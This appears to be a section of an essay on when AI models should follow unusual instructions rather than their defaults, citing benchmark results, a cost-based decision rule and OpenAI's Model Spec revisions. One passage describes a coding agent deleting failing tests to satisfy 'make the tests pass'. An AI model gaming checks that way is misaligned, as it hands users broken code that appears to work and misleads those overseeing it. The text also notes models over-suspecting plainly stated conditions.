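| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 12.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts obedience as failure, so a low score there need not reflect the loss of critical judgment that Góral and colleagues infer from tuned models' low scores. DeepSeekMath's perfect score in that column means it disobeyed a clear order every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did what each version of the prompt called for, objecting when the prompt said an answer might be missing and picking a letter when the prompt demanded one. A user might have preferred a comment in the middle version, but the model could clearly notice the problem.

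The high scores of base models are also ambiguous. A base model that continues the prompt with "0" gets credit for judgment, but it may have just ignored the instruction to answer with a letter. GPT-4o's result is harder to defend, because it nearly always picked a wrong number even after a warning. Either a strong habit of choosing an option or strict obedience to the word "solely" would explain this.

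Two further tests support obedience as part of the explanation. Across four models, removing the instruction to answer only with A or B led to more objections. Llama's success rate averaged 80% across six wordings of that instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also greatly increased objections. The models date from 2024, but a model faces the same choice however capable it is.

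People can also fail to notice that a question has no valid answer. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no valid option. Participants spotted an average of 2.02 of the three, and 14 spotted none. They also report that over 80% struggled with these questions, which doesn't fit the other figures. An average of 2.02 means 101 correct responses in total, all from the other 36 people, who could have given at most 108. So at most seven of those 36 missed any, and at most 21 of the 50 participants (42%) missed one or more.

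A model has more reason to object when the options are dangerous. In 50 scenarios where every option was unsafe or blatantly wrong, GPT-4o refused to choose 98% of the time after a warning, 88% with no added comment, and 68% when told to choose anyway. One question asked how to clean with bleach and offered two options, mixing it with ammonia or leaving the container open indoors. A model that always follows instructions would pick one. Training that makes models more obedient could therefore weaken habits that protect users, unless the training data also includes cases like this one.

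### When a default should yield

On one view, a clear and harmless instruction should always outrank a habit. Users who want the usual answer can ask for it, and often get it without asking, but if the model ignores an unusual instruction, the user has no other way to ask. The user may also not notice the failure. For example, a teacher who requests wrong options for a thousand quiz questions may miss the few where the model supplied the right answer.

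The other view is that defaults reflect what people usually want, so a model that discards them will serve people badly. Requests leave most things unsaid, and some contain mistakes. Suppose a user pastes an 80-word email and asks for a summary in 300 words. The instruction is clear and harmless, but summaries are normally shorter than the original, so the user probably meant 30 words.

A small calculation helps to separate these cases. Let q be the probability that the person means the instruction as written. Let a be the cost of ignoring an instruction the person meant, and b the cost of following one the person didn't mean. Following it is better than falling back on the default when

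q · a > (1 − q) · b

If wrongly following the instruction is as bad as wrongly ignoring it, the model should follow it when q is above one half. In the email example, q may well be lower. For "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly", q is close to 1, because hardly anyone types that by accident. Even if wrongly following the instruction were ten times as bad as wrongly ignoring it, the model should still follow it when q is above 10/11, or about 91%.

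The two views disagree less than they seem to, because the second supports using a default only as far as it is evidence of what the user wants. Nearly everyone who submits a four-option question wants the correct option, which is a fact about P(t | x). But nearly everyone who also asks for an incorrect option wants one, which is a fact about P(t | x, i). A model that picks the correct option despite that request has used the right prior but given the instruction too little weight. This is a reason to prefer remedies that give the instruction more weight over those that erase the prior, such as symbol tuning in the smallest Flan-PaLM model.

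Asking about a doubtful instruction, or following it and adding a comment, is often better than either choice. In the email example, the model could write a 30-word summary and mention the odd length. But a program that expects one letter may fail if the model adds a sentence, and a question interrupts an agent meant to work alone. Models can also be too suspicious. The reasoning models in Jang and colleagues' study treated plainly stated conditions as typos, which amounts to setting q far too low.

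How a model should treat a false claim in a prompt depends on what the user asks. If a passage gives Tokyo as the capital of Russia, a user who wants to know the actual capital should get "Moscow", while a user who asks what the passage gives as the capital should get "Tokyo". Pandere and colleagues found that tuned models resist short false claims. This resistance helps with the first question and hurts with the second, so training that simply increases or decreases it will improve answers to one and worsen answers to the other.

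An instruction can also be incomplete because its purpose seems too obvious to mention. A programmer who tells a coding agent to make the tests pass wants working code, and deleting the failing tests would follow the instruction literally without fixing the code. The person asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash likewise assumes that the car has to get there. In these cases the default supplies what the instruction left out rather than competing with it, and a model without that default would need much longer instructions.

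### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public guidance tries to combine the two views. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for instructions that contain typos or omit their purpose. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 29, 2026 announcement of the current version, says that models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use judgment in situations those instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent.

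*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a chain of command that determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. A new subsection of the spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what someone wants. In the terms used above, context is evidence about q. For example, an earlier message about a form with a 300-word minimum would make the odd request for a summary sensible.

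The update also drops much of the detailed style guidance. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included defaults for things such as bullet points and code snippets. Removing a default from the document doesn't remove the habit from a model, which may have learned it from many thousands of responses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods to help them internalize the principles. The report likens the approach to that of Anthropic, which guides its models with a written constitution.

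The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. When the instruction, the context and the usual default all favor the same response, an example can't teach a model which signal should take priority, as with unanimous prompts in instruction tuning. A pair of examples could, such as the request for a 300-word summary with and without the message about the form.
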